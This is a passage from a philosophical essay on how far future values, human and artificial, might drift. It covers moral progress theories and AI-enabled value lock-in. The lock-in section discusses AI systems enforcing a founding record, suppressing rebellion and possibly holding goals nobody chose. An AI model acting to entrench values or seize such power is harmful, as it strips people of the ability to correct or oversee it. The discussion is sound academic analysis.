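2. From patterns in these preferences, she can work out logical words such as "not", and how likely the speaker thinks each sentence is.
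3. If the speaker becomes confident of one sentence whenever it rains nearby, the interpreter can guess that it means "it is raining".
4. Such guesses work only if the same things cause similar beliefs and desires in both of them. She therefore has to treat the speaker as largely rational, largely right about the world, and in agreement with many of her own values.
5. So if nobody could understand a creature in this way, even in principle, it doesn't have strange thoughts. It has nothing that we would call thoughts.

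For Davidson, this shared ground also makes disagreement possible. Two people can't disagree about whether honour matters more than comfort unless they mean roughly the same thing by each word. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) describes his related argument that different cultures or periods do not conceptualise the world in fundamentally different ways. If that is right, historians should be able to understand any past society's values, given enough evidence.

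Tests of AI preferences also depend on the AI and the researchers understanding the options in much the same way. Mazeika and colleagues had to assume this when they asked language models to choose between descriptions of outcomes. The assumption is reasonable for models that learned from human text, but it would be less reasonable for a mind with a very different history.

In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Lillehammer accepts Davidson's theory of interpretation for the sake of argument, but finds that it requires agreement only on a limited range of basic values, the ones we need to see someone as acting for reasons at all. Davidson himself placed fairness and justice far from this core. So on this theory, people could understand each other perfectly and still disagree about justice.

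The overlap with a machine could be smaller still. Suppose a robot looks for electricity when its battery is low, avoids fire and repairs its own arm. An interpreter could use this behaviour to learn its words for power, heat and damage. She might then discover that it does all this only to keep arranging pebbles in rows of seventeen. She would share several of its practical aims but not its final one.

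Davidson's last step also depends on how we use the word "thought". Suppose machines diverted rivers and dismantled mountains in a steady pattern that nobody could ever interpret. Davidson would deny that the machines had values, but that would not change what they did to the landscape. The phrase "in principle" leaves room for values that no human will ever understand in practice. Lu imagines that a superintelligence's ethics might be too abstract for humans to grasp, much as our morality is for ants. If we could interpret such a mind only after a million years of study, Davidson could accept that it had thoughts, but its values would be unintelligible to everyone who had to live with it before then.

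### Whether successors' values deserve respect

Understanding a value doesn't settle how we should treat those who hold it. Berlin understood Nazi values but thought people had to fight them, by war if necessary. We might have no good reason to interfere with a harmless machine that worshipped wood, even if we never understood why it did.

Bernard Williams defends judging from a human point of view in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He claims that humans matter to humans, not that they matter most from the point of view of the universe, because he thinks the universe has no point of view. Critics call this attitude speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replies that racists usually give further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, while "she is a human being" can be a reason to help someone on its own. He then imagines wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world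 would be better without us, and he thinks the only question left in that case might be which side we are on.

Williams's question is easier to answer about invaders than about successors. Our successors might be our genetically edited great-grandchildren, or brain emulations who remember a human childhood. Loyalty to humanity doesn't settle whether they are on our side, or whether there are two sides.

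Other people think successors' values may deserve respect whether or not we share them. Some utilitarians hold that happiness is equally good whoever feels it, so they could welcome successors who were much happier than us but cared about nothing else that we care about. Others argue that people already love many beings who aren't related to them, and might come to love an artificial mind as they love a child. A preference for our own kind may be part of human biology, but so is the urge to hurt rivals, which most people try to control.

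People also argue that we have no right to expect our descendants to keep our values, since our ancestors would have hated many of them. This argument is most persuasive if we imagine descendants who are slightly more tolerant than we are. But someone who says she accepts whatever values come next should also imagine a society that approves of rape. If she objects to that, she doesn't think values deserve respect just because our successors hold them.

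It may also matter whether the successors exist yet. On one view, people who decide not to create a certain kind of mind wrong nobody, because no such mind ever existed to want anything. Others think the happiness it would have had is a reason to create it. But both sides could agree that once a mind exists, it may have claims on its creators, even if they dislike its values.

Lu argues that moral relativism, the view that the truth of a moral judgement depends on the culture or person making it, is too human-centred to deal with superintelligence, at least in its present form. In Lu's account, relativists avoid blaming people from other cultures because they themselves would probably have made the same judgements if they had grown up there. This reasoning doesn't extend to a superintelligence, because no human can imagine growing up as one. A relativist could therefore note that humans and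 the machine disagree, but could not justify the machine's judgements to humans, and would have little advice to give if the disagreement threatened human survival.

A relativist could reply that moral truth depends on a culture's standards whether or not she can imagine belonging to it. Lu's objection therefore seems stronger against one argument for tolerance than against relativism itself.

If the same moral facts hold for everyone, a superintelligence would probably be better than we are at discovering them, which is a reason to defer to it. But if we couldn't follow its reasoning, we couldn't tell a moral discovery from a fault in its training. Because malfunctioning systems can be incomprehensible too, an incomprehensible ethics would be weak evidence that superintelligence had arrived, although Lu suggests it would be a significant sign.

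### A long series of approved steps

Values can become alien without anyone ever adopting one that seemed alien at the time. Imagine six generations in one town:

1. People keep the streets quiet at night so that their neighbours can sleep.
2. Their children find that quiet also helps them to think, and add quiet hours during the day.
3. The next generation admires people who can stay quiet, because it takes self-control.
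4. The next treats quiet as good in itself, as some people treat good manners.
5. The next can edit its children's genes, and makes them find speech slightly unpleasant so that keeping quiet will be easier for them.
6. Those children find conversation and music tiresome, and let both die out.

The first generation would probably be horrified by a town where nobody sings, tells a joke or says a word to a dying parent. But every generation approved of the change it made, and could probably have explained it to the one before. People at one end of a series of generations may be unable to understand those at the other, even if adjacent generations always understand each other. If Berlin's and Davidson's tests required only that each generation could understand the next, they would not limit how far values could change over the whole series.

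The tests also give different answers about when the values became alien. On Foot's test, quiet lost its connection to human good in the fourth generation, when people stopped needing a further reason for it. That change hardly affected daily life. People in the first generation would probably object much more to the fifth generation's gene editing, even though they could easily understand its purpose.

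A simple model shows how the line between acceptable and alien values moves. Suppose each generation shifts a tenth of the weight from its existing values to new ones, and would reject any society in which the values it held had less than half of the total weight. After *n* steps, the first generation's values keep a share of 0.9ⁿ. This share is 53% after six steps and 48% after seven, so the first generation would reject the society after the seventh step. People living after the third step would accept that society and draw their own line after the tenth. No generation rejects the next one, but after 44 steps the original values have less than 1% of the weight.

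Approval can also come before or after a change. People sometimes resist a change in themselves for months and are later glad of it. If later approval is enough, almost any change could pass, because an engineer could alter a mind to make it grateful for the alteration. Approval in advance is a stricter test, but every generation in the town could pass it.

These problems make it hard to say who could judge that values had gone too far. The last generation would approve of whatever values it ended up with. Giving every generation a veto over all later changes would, in this model, have the same effect as giving one only to the first generation, because it always objects soonest. An outsider would bring her own values, and if Davidson is right, she would have to share some of ours to understand the dispute.

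Members of the first generation wouldn't all agree on whether later values are alien to them. Some of Carlsmith's friends, for example, would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss that Yudkowsky considers worthless. The first generation would also be dead long before the seventh step, so they couldn't judge the values held then. They could leave a written standard, but later people would interpret words such as "kindness" according to their own values.

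An AI might instead try to work out what the first generation would have said if it had known all the facts and had plenty of time to think. But long reflection can also change a person's values through small steps, each of which she approves. After enough reflection, even the first generation might approve of the silent town. If the AI allowed them less time, someone would have to choose how much, and that choice could determine whether they approved.

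## Whether theories of moral progress set a limit

A standard that didn't depend on anyone's approval would avoid this problem. By such a standard, the silent town could be a mistake even if every generation, including the first, came to like it. Theories of moral progress are attempts to explain what makes one set of values better than another, although some of them rely more on people's own judgements than such a standard would.

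Most of these theories also predict that societies tend to move towards better values, at least in some circumstances. This prediction can fail even if a theory's standard for better values is right, because a society may drift away from the best values without noticing. A theory therefore sets a limit on future value change only if its standard rules some values out and something stops societies from adopting those values.

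### Values that get closer to the truth

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that history supports this view, because societies around the world have moved towards the same values. He calls these values liberal, in a broad sense that includes the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's annual murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now.

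Genes change too slowly to explain the shift toward liberal values. Open racism, for example, was socially acceptable in much of the United States until the 1960s, too recently for genetic change to explain why attitudes shifted. Culture can change quickly enough, but Huemer thinks it would be a strange coincidence if unrelated causes had pushed opinion on war, torture, slavery and votes for women in the same direction. He concludes that liberal values are roughly correct and that people are slowly discovering this.

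1. Societies begin with badly mistaken moral beliefs, because emotion, self-interest and custom distort people's judgement.
2. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of the mistakes.
3. Even they rarely move far from the views around them, since a slightly unfamiliar position is much easier to take seriously than a radically unfamiliar one.
4. They tend to argue better than their opponents and to have more influence, so society moves a little in their direction.
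5. The next reformers start from there.

John Locke argued that Christians should tolerate other religions, but he excluded atheists because he thought nobody could trust their promises. Once people had accepted toleration between religions, extending it to atheists was a smaller step.

The third step limits how fast values can change but not how far, and it may not apply to AI. A machine that could consider a radically unfamiliar position as easily as a familiar one might get as far in a day as human reformers do in centuries.

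Huemer thinks people learn moral truths by the same general capacity that lets them learn mathematics. If so, an AI that was good at mathematics might be good at ethics too. But it might not act on what it learned. Huemer explains abolition partly by people's tendency to get rid of practices they regard as seriously unjust, and an AI might recognise an injustice without caring about it.

Peter Singer also gives reasoning a central role. According to Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023), Singer sees moral progress mainly as an expanding circle of concern and thinks reasoning is naturally "expansionist". Once people ask why a custom should protect only their own group, they may find that the same reasons apply to outsiders. This reasoning extends easily to other kinds of mind, since an AI that can suffer would have a claim to be included.

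The expanding circle can grow no further once it includes every being that can be harmed. But people who agreed that all these beings count could still change their minds about what is good for those beings, how to rank their interests and what anyone owes them.

Reasoning doesn't always lead people to extend moral concern more widely. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat is arguably treating similar cases differently. She could become consistent by giving up the meat or by deciding that dog fighting is acceptable. Both options are consistent, so consistency alone can't explain why people have often chosen the more generous one.

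### Other explanations of the liberal trend

Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) mocks the argument that convergence on moral values is evidence of their objective truth by comparing it to the spread of neckties. People in a dozen civilisations have also converged on wearing ties, but they did so by copying one another, and nobody concludes that ties are the objectively correct choice.

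Hopster develops this sort of objection in detail. The reforms on Huemer's list influenced one another, so it is less surprising that they went the same way. Opposition to slavery was closely linked to opposition to racism, and campaigners for racial and for sexual equality in the United States both appealed to rights. Countries also influenced one another, as when they negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together in 1948, soon after a war that had shown what a violently racist government could do. Many countries were also becoming richer, healthier and better educated, and similar conditions often lead to similar problems and solutions.

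The timing of abolition also fits this account better. People had argued against slavery long before the nineteenth century, but the arguments succeeded only once wage labour offered a workable alternative. If recognising a moral truth was the main cause of abolition, it is unclear why that recognition had so little effect for so long. Huemer can answer that biases take centuries to wear away, which may be true, but the same answer would also fit abolition in 1400 or 2400.

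Liberal values may still be true, but if trade, wealth and shared experience produced the convergence, it might stop or reverse when those conditions change. Hopster also expects values to change a lot when the range of people taking part in moral discussion changes a lot, as it did when women and former slaves joined it. By the same reasoning, values might change greatly if ems or AI systems joined the discussion with interests that no human has, although all of Hopster's examples involve humans.

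Sauer rejects Huemer and Hopster's shared premise that there has been much convergence to explain. He argues that people everywhere have always agreed on the most basic values. A socialist and a supporter of free markets, for example, may despise each other even though both care about the poor and disagree only about which system helps the poor more. If most moral disagreement is like this, much of what looks like past value change was a change in beliefs about facts.

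This would make the largest past change in basic values smaller than it seems and suggest that human values have a stable core. But it's hard to reconcile with Morris's history, in which farmers and foragers disagreed about whether hierarchy was good. Sauer could reply that both wanted a society that worked, but almost any two societies agree on something that general, and a stable core of that kind would allow nearly everything people have fought over. Even if humans do agree, we can't infer from this what an AI will value.

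### A destination, but no maximum distance

If Huemer is right and societies keep getting closer to the moral truth, their values would end up near it, so moral realism would limit which values they could end up with. How much their values would still have to change would depend on how wrong present values are.

If changes in values were shrinking over time, their sizes could help to estimate how much change remains. Suppose each century's change is a fixed fraction *r* of the one before and always in the same direction. All future changes would then add up to *r*/(1 − *r*) times the latest one. If *r* is 0.5, the remaining change equals that of the latest century. If *r* is 0.9, it is 9 times as large, and if *r* is 0.99, it is 99 times as large. Nobody can measure value change well enough to tell 0.9 from 0.99. In any case, Huemer thinks the liberal trend has accelerated over the last two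 centuries and even the last fifty years, and the sizes of growing changes don't indicate where the trend will end.

Huemer says that we know some ways we should not act, such as holding slaves, but perhaps not quite how we should act. He doesn't claim that moral progress is about to end. Future progress may bring only minor corrections to present values if our remaining mistakes are small, but it could require more change than has occurred in history if they are large.

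The moral truth might also be strange, so a realist could have reason to expect future values alien to present-day humans. People would probably reach those values by small steps that seemed reasonable at the time, as the people of the silent town did. A realist can say that only one of the two series of steps leads to the truth, but the people taking the steps might not be able to tell which series they were in.

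The philosopher William MacAskill thinks present values may well be far from the best ones. In the essay series *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), he compares reaching an extremely good future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The voyage is easier if the island is large and close, if the ship steers well, or if a few small boats can get there without everyone else. He and Fin Moorhouse argue that the island is small and that future people are unlikely to steer towards it.

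MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future "near-best" if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If only a narrow range of possible futures is near-best, society might still reach one in either of two ways. Most people might come to hold the right moral view and want to act on it. Or only some people might hold it, but they could get most of what they wanted by trading and compromising with everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave out the possibility that people with the right view win by force, since they see no reason to think being right helps anyone win a fight.

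MacAskill puts humanity's chance of avoiding extinction and similar catastrophes this century above 80%, but expects the future that follows to be less than 10% as good as it could be. At exactly 80% and 10%, removing the risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, of the value of the best feasible future. Making any surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

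These percentages measure how good the future is, not how far its values are from the right ones. If value is fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, even a small gap in values could explain MacAskill's low estimate, so the estimate is compatible with the needed change in values being small or large. MacAskill does suggest that the gap between today's world and the utopia most people would describe may be tiny compared with the gap between that utopia and the best feasible future. He also advises people to assume they have almost no idea what the best futures would look like.

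AI systems could converge on the right moral view even if people don't. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that a society run by such systems might reach a near-best future if they were also motivated to act on that view. MacAskill adds that people who don't believe in moral truth can read "the correct view" as the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. This makes convergence less likely, though, because two people who reflected perfectly might still want different things, in which case there would be more than one best future.

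### Solving problems without a final goal

In *A method for moral progress*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (2022) describes moral progress as "progress from rather than progress to". He thinks it doesn't need a destination, because people make progress by overcoming the problems of their current situation. His main examples are the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love. Similarly, someone choosing between a Picasso and a Dalí doesn't need to know which painting is the best in the world, a comparison Sauer takes from the economist Amartya Sen.

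If moral progress has no destination and each solution creates a new problem, values could keep changing indefinitely. They could also return to where they started, even if each change solved the worst problem of its time. A society might adopt strict rules to escape disorder, relax them because they are stifling, and bring them back when disorder returns.

Much depends on what counts as a solution. Forcibly sterilising every teenager would end teenage pregnancy, but hardly anyone would call this progress. The philosopher Amanda Roth, whose similar theory Sauer discusses, answers that a real solution must not create more serious problems, and that people must judge what is a problem by the values they already hold. In the silent town, the parents who edited their children's genes made it easier for the children to keep quiet. By the parents' own values, this might have been a solution.

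Kitcher has a further safeguard, an ideal conversation that includes everyone's perspective. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* reports that he thinks past progress was needlessly slow, and that people could speed it up by working out what they would agree on in such a conversation. A townsman who loved singing could then have objected to the gene editing, but the children couldn't have, since they didn't exist yet and would have grown up finding music tiresome. It is unclear whose perspective counts when a decision determines what the people affected will want.

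Kitcher (2012) sees ethics as a long series of "experiments of living" in which societies tried to deal with the difficulties of the social life our ancestors evolved, mainly that people cared about one another only to a limited extent. A clan of loyal em copies would have much less of this difficulty, so the theory could still apply to them, but we would judge their values by how well they dealt with different problems. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, doubt that even humans are likely to make the sort of long-term progress Kitcher's theory needs.

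### Inclusive morality as a luxury

Some writers argue that human nature limits moral progress. Our ancestors lived in small groups that competed for food and territory, so evolution favoured people who helped their own group and distrusted others. On this view, humans can extend their concern somewhat further but are now close to the limit.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell reply by comparing hostility to outsiders with the armour of water fleas. Some water fleas can grow protective spines and helmets, but these slow them down and use energy, so the fleas grow them only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water. Buchanan and Powell think hostility to outsiders may likewise develop when people grow up with signs of disease, scarcity or attack from other groups. In safer conditions, it would be a disadvantage because it would hinder trade, marriage and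 alliances between groups. Early humans seem to have traded over long distances, which would have been difficult if they had always been hostile to strangers.

Buchanan and Powell suggest that a dial may be a better image than a switch, since people can be more or less inclusive. They also say that their case requires only that people are flexible, not that evolution favoured inclusiveness directly. They conclude that evolution limits human morality much less than the pessimists think, and that nobody yet knows where the limits are.

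Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning that it is likely to become widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions in which humans evolved. They expect people to become less inclusive if those conditions return, or if enough people believe that they have. So the theory doesn't predict a single direction of change. They say that the recent trend towards inclusion is not inevitable, and perhaps not even probable.

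A pessimist could answer that this concedes most of the argument. If people are inclusive only when they are safe and comfortable, human nature does rule out inclusive morality in the conditions that most humans have lived in. That seems right about the past, but it also makes the past a weaker guide to the future, since large numbers of people have lived in rich and secure societies for only a few generations. The historical record may not yet show how inclusive people can become, even if human nature sets a definite limit.

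The theory should apply fairly well to the first ems, because they would have human psychology. If Hanson's ems experienced competition for work as a threat from rival clans, they might become less inclusive than people in rich countries are now. But they would have no infectious diseases to fear, so it's hard to say how inclusive they would be. An AI system that had never been human wouldn't respond to threats by becoming less inclusive unless it picked up a similar tendency from its training.

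### A bias towards improvement

Sauer makes a stronger prediction, arguing that social change is biased in favour of moral improvement, even though there are no moral facts or perfect end state for it to move towards. He judges improvement mostly by familiar standards, such as greater wellbeing, equality and freedom, fewer pointless or harmful rules, and less brutal enforcement of the useful ones.

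The bias comes from how people pass on their customs. Each generation copies most of what it inherits, with small changes. People also copy neighbours who seem to be doing well, and they move to places where they expect to be treated better. Customs that serve more people's interests therefore tend to spread. Magdeburg, in what is now Germany, stopped holding fathers liable for murders committed by their sons, and more than 80 cities eventually copied its laws and institutions. Punishing only the culprit was fairer, and it probably deterred crime better, since a murderer could no longer shift part of the penalty onto his family.

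Sauer points out that writers on this subject rarely say how reliable the trend has to be. A small bias towards progress would be enough in the long run. Suppose each generation has a 55% chance of taking one step forwards and a 45% chance of taking one step back. The chance that the society is worse than when it started is 26% after ten generations and about 13% after 100. After 10,000 it is practically zero, and the society would typically be about 1,000 steps ahead. Such a bias gives change a direction without limiting how far it goes, and the historical record could easily be too short to reveal it.

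Sauer suggests that moral progress may come in a series of S-shaped phases rather than in steady steps. Each phase starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, after which a society may enter another phase or decline. If he is right, a long period with little change would be weak evidence that values had reached a limit, because a pause between phases would look much the same as the end of the final phase.

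According to Sauer, moral progress will occur wherever intelligent problem-solvers learn from one another and can shape their own surroundings. Ems and advanced AI systems could easily fit this description. But the bias toward progress depends on whose interests determine which customs spread. Magdeburg's laws spread because cities chose them and people could move. If employers decide which ems get copied, customs that suit employers will spread. AI systems that chose freely among societies would favour whatever served their own interests, and humans might not see the result as progress.

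### Judging across a moral revolution

All these theories need a way to compare values before and after a large change. This is difficult if the change also alters the standards people use to judge it. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described a similar problem in science, where a revolution can change which questions matter and what counts as a good answer. Scientists on each side can then reason well by their own standards and still reject each other's conclusions.

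A moral revolution can divide people in three related ways:

- They notice different things. Few people paid much attention to the mistreatment of children as a distinct kind of wrong until the idea of child abuse spread in the later twentieth century. Many now regard it as the worst thing one person can do to another.
- They mean different things by the same words. During the campaign against the slave trade, British ideas of civilisation changed to include the interests of workers, whom people had previously seen mainly as a means of producing it.
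- They follow different practices, with different ideas about who is responsible for what. Many Britons who pitied slaves in distant colonies didn't think that ending slavery was any business of theirs.

If people before and after a moral revolution share no standard, each group can call its own values better, and "progress" seems to mean only "change that produced people like us". The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams avoids this problem by arguing that moral progress never introduces new concepts and only deepens people's understanding of old ones, such as justice. The two groups would then have concepts in common, which would set a kind of limit. But if the meaning of "justice" depends on the other concepts around it, and a revolution changes many of them at once, people may go on using the word for a different concept.

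One reply is that people have bodies and needs as well as arguments, so they can find that life goes better under one set of values than another, even if they can't justify the switch in terms their former selves would have accepted. They also hold many values at once, some of which conflict, so they can use one part of their outlook to criticise another. On this view, changing sides in a moral revolution is rather like becoming fluent in a language. It isn't irrational just because people don't argue themselves into it.

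People can use the idea of progress in two ways. Those who want to improve their own society must be able to say why one practice is better than another. Those who want to protect an achievement, such as the end of legal slavery, may reasonably judge the past by concepts that nobody had at the time. The second use can't limit future change, because the people of the silent town could celebrate their own history in the same way.

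Sauer thinks the problem is less serious than it looks, because later standards usually grow out of earlier ones. He imagines a society of chess players, many of whom dislike the rules. They try a few rules from poker, find that these suit more people, and gradually adopt the rest. They end up playing poker, but they got there by learning from experience rather than by suddenly adopting new rules and declaring the old ones inferior.

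Both replies assume that something stays fixed while values change, giving people a standard for judging whether life is going better. Human needs have worked reasonably well as that standard so far. They would work less well as a shared standard for humans and an AI, which might need only electricity and spare parts. They might not work at all for people who could edit their needs to fit their values.

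## Whether value change could stop, and whether it should be restrained

People who could edit their needs to fit their values could also edit both so that neither ever changed again, and future values would then change less than past ones. Some causes of change might also weaken without anyone planning it. Much past change came from young people replacing old ones, but minds with saved copies need not die. Hanson expects change to slow once innovation runs out, and societies might converge on the same values. These unplanned trends would not stop change completely, but a government that wanted to stop it might one day have the means.

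### How AI could preserve a set of values

In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) explain what those means might be. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, would let people preserve detailed descriptions of a wide variety of values and build institutions that would probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They focus mainly on whether this would be feasible, not on how likely anyone is to do it.

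1. A digital record can hold a person's or a society's values in great detail.
2. AI systems can work out what those values require in situations that the founders never imagined.
3. The systems can remain faithful to the record, because they can check one another and restore any that have changed.
4. An institution run by such systems could prevent rebellion if it had far more power than anyone else.
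5. It could also survive natural disasters and attacks from outside.

Storing values is probably the easiest part of preserving them. A written constitution leaves out most of what its writers cared about, but a digital record could include emulations of the writers. Computers can also repair damaged copies by comparing them and keeping whatever most of them agree on. Suppose the record contains 10¹⁵ bits, each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping on any day, and a computer repairs every copy daily. With nine copies, an error survives only if the same bit flips in at least five of them on the same day. The chance of any such error in a million years is about 1 in 20,000. With eleven copies, the chance is still below 1 in 5,000 after a trillion years. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, but a hostile engineer might alter all of them at once.

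Interpreting the founders' values is harder. Suppose the founders wanted every person to have one vote, and a thousand years later an em makes a million copies of herself who merge their memories every evening. Officials could wake a saved founder and ask how many votes the em should get, but they would first have to explain the new world to him, and their explanation could influence his answer. If they deleted him afterwards and woke a fresh copy for the next case, he would never learn from earlier ones, but if they kept him running, his values might drift. The institution has to learn new facts without changing its values, although new facts often change what people think a value requires.

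The step about faithfulness assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. If developers failed, values might still become permanent, but they could be values no human had chosen.

Gaining and keeping power may be the most doubtful step. Human rulers depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and AI systems could replace both. But the institution would need to have no serious rival, perhaps because most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would also need a yearly chance of falling below about 1 in 1.4 million, if that chance stayed the same every year. The danger might shrink once the institution had dealt with its early enemies, and it could spread copies of itself across many planets to survive disasters. Nobody can say much about the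 risk from a more advanced alien civilisation.

### Lasting effects without complete control

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, one of the essays in *Better Futures*, MacAskill argues for a broader claim, that events with permanent effects are likely to occur soon. A process is path-dependent if its outcome depends on what happened along the way, and the dependence is persistent if the effects of early events never fade. A society's values could be persistently path-dependent even if they never stopped changing.

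The mechanisms fall into two groups. People could gain more control over the future, for example by living indefinitely or by designing the minds that come after them. Disruption could also decline, since a society that had already made most possible inventions would face fewer surprises. MacAskill adds the idea of "lock-in escape velocity", in which a group that takes power without the technology to rule forever only has to rule long enough to acquire the means to rule longer. A regime that could expect to last 50 years might use that time to develop technology that let it last 500.

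However, each extension has to arrive before the regime falls. A regime that needed ten extensions and had a 90% chance of getting each one in time would have only about a 35% chance of getting them all. Escape becomes likely only if later extensions are much more likely to arrive in time than early ones.

Values could also settle without anyone enforcing them. Suppose a colony starts with two people, one who prizes honour above all and one who prizes comfort. Newcomers arrive one at a time, and each adopts the values of a colonist chosen at random. Nobody leaves or changes values. The share of colonists who prize honour will fluctuate at first and then settle, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. If the first newcomer adopts honour, the expected final share rises from a half to two thirds, while the thousandth newcomer can change the expected final share by less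 than a tenth of a percentage point.

A few early choices fixed the colony's share at, say, 70%. Someone who studied only its later history would correctly conclude that its values hardly change, but might mistakenly attribute the 70% to something about human nature. Real colonists sometimes change their minds, which would weaken or remove the lasting effect of those early choices.

### A large change before permanence

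Lock-in limits how far values can move afterward, but not how far they move before it. If each generation again shifted a tenth of the weight to new values, the first generation's values would keep 90% of the weight if lock-in came after one generation, but only about 10% if it came after 22, even though values would be equally stable after lock-in in both cases.

Locking in values could itself cause the largest change in them. If a small group with unusual values controlled the first very powerful AI systems, it could impose those values on everyone and then preserve them. Most people now value some freedom to disagree with their rulers, and a government that wanted to rule forever might have to suppress that freedom. So even if we knew that values would soon become permanent, we couldn't infer that they would stay close to today's.

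History contains no good precedent for such stability. The Catholic Church has lasted almost 2,000 years, but it long tolerated slavery and now condemns it, so its survival isn't evidence that a set of values can stay fixed. Two thousand years is also short compared with a million. If we have no idea whether an institution is early or late in its life, one that has lasted *t* years has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of lasting at least *s* more. The Church's chance of lasting another million years would be about 0.2%.

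This figure is weak evidence against lasting lock-in by AI, though. Past institutions relied on people who died, forgot things and quarrelled over what the founders had meant, and saved minds might avoid much of this. Any doubts about using past value change to set a limit for new kinds of mind also apply to using past collapses to estimate how long such minds could keep their values.

### What the prospect of moral change might mean now

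Lasting effects would make it more important to correct moral mistakes early, and our society is probably making some. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that nearly every past society made serious moral errors, and that it would be suspicious if ours were the first not to. Bentham's Bulldog is a pseudonymous blogger who wrote the essay while visiting Forethought, the research organisation that published *Better Futures*. One possible error is that people rarely consider the suffering of wild animals, which make up almost all sentient beings. Most people have never thought about this suffering, rather than having decided that it is unimportant.

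In *The normative significance of future moral revolutions*, Danaher and Hopster identify eight possible answers to what future moral revolutions should mean for people's present values. They compare how the answers depend on certainty, on whether they concern belief or action, and on assumptions about ethics and the nature of morality, but don't argue that any of them is correct. The example of an imaginary woman who eats meat and expects her descendants to condemn it helps show why each of these factors matters.

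How she can respond depends on how certain she is. If she is sure that this particular change is coming, she might give up meat, or try to hasten or prevent the change. If she expects some moral revolution but has no idea which, she can't tell what to give up. She might instead support research that could reveal moral mistakes, and prefer laws and buildings that later people could easily alter. In *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions (New Paper)*, Danaher calls this dependence on certainty one of the article's key insights.

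A person's beliefs and actions can change separately. Someone who eats meat could become less confident that it is acceptable but carry on eating it. She could also stop eating it without changing her mind, because she doesn't want her grandchildren to be ashamed of her.

**The nature of morality.** If she is a moral realist, her descendants' opinion is evidence about whether meat-eating is wrong, but only if they are likely to know better than she does. It would be poor evidence if they had inherited an edited gene that made meat disgust them. If she thinks moral truth depends on a culture's own standards, their disagreement doesn't show that she is wrong by the standards of her culture. If she thinks the right values are those she would hold after careful reflection, she needs to know whether their values changed through something like that reflection or for unrelated reasons.

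Ethical assumptions can matter even when people agree on all this. A utilitarian who foresaw a good moral revolution might try to hasten it by any effective means. Someone who thought people have a right to govern themselves by their own values might object to those means, even if she welcomed the result.

Genetic engineering makes the problem practical. *Anticipatory gaps challenge the public governance of heritable human genome editing* points out that governments tend to judge new technologies by whether people now find them acceptable, although future generations would receive most of the benefits and harms of heritable enhancement. The article calls the possible mismatch between their moral views and ours the "anticipatory gap". A government can't close the gap just by predicting what future people will approve of, because editing might also change what they approve of.

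### Preserving present values

The most direct way to restrain value change is to build institutions that preserve the values people hold now. If value is fragile, as Yudkowsky argues, even a slight drift could eventually lead us to lose nearly everything we care about. Another reason to preserve present values is that people already know roughly what it is like to live by them. According to Bentham's Bulldog, the AI researcher David Duvenaud seems to favour a version of this approach.

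Stopping value change would also preserve our mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog compares it to the ancient Egyptians forcing every later society to share their values so that the future wouldn't seem alien to them. Believing that our values are better than the Egyptians' would not set us apart, since they could have said the same about the people before them. Our mistakes could also do much more harm in a larger civilisation. If most future minds are digital and today's values leave people indifferent to them, a society that kept those values permanently might make trillions of digital minds suffer and never see a reason to stop.

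A more modest version would preserve present values only near Earth. Humans would control the solar system, and other decision-makers would use the rest of the universe. Most people have no plans for distant galaxies, so they might lose little that they care about. But nothing would protect beings within the solar system from our mistakes. Many people would also object if they were horrified by what others did in the distant galaxies.

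### Preserving a few features and leaving the rest open

MacAskill thinks committing to any narrow vision of the future now would be a great mistake. He proposes that people aim instead for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He suggests that such a society would face a very low risk of extinction and similar catastrophes, allow many moral views to flourish, keep many possible futures open, and make major decisions carefully and reflectively.

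This would protect some conditions for changing values well without deciding in advance what those values should become. Commitments could also be temporary. For example, an agreement between governments on using resources in space might expire after 30 years unless they renewed it. Later people would then have to justify keeping it.

However, even a short list of protected features contains values. A religious group that thinks false beliefs damn people forever may not want many moral views to flourish. Society could let the group gain power and perhaps abolish the list, or stop the group and so restrict which values can win. The protections might not last long if any majority can remove them, but making them impossible to remove would be a small lock-in.

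It is also unclear how much the features would protect. If people can change everything else, competition that no one controls may decide which values spread. A society could keep open debate and careful procedures while its members gradually came to care only about output. More protections would reduce this danger, but each would move the proposal closer to preserving present values.

Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point, arguing that either values on the most important questions stay roughly the same, which requires lock-in, or they drift until they are alien to us. This leaves out the pulled walk, in which values keep changing but stay within a range because something draws them back. Protecting whatever draws them back might keep values understandable to us without fixing them. Someone who favours this approach would still have to identify what draws values back and explain why it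 would work on other kinds of mind.

### Entrusting decisions to AI that reflects

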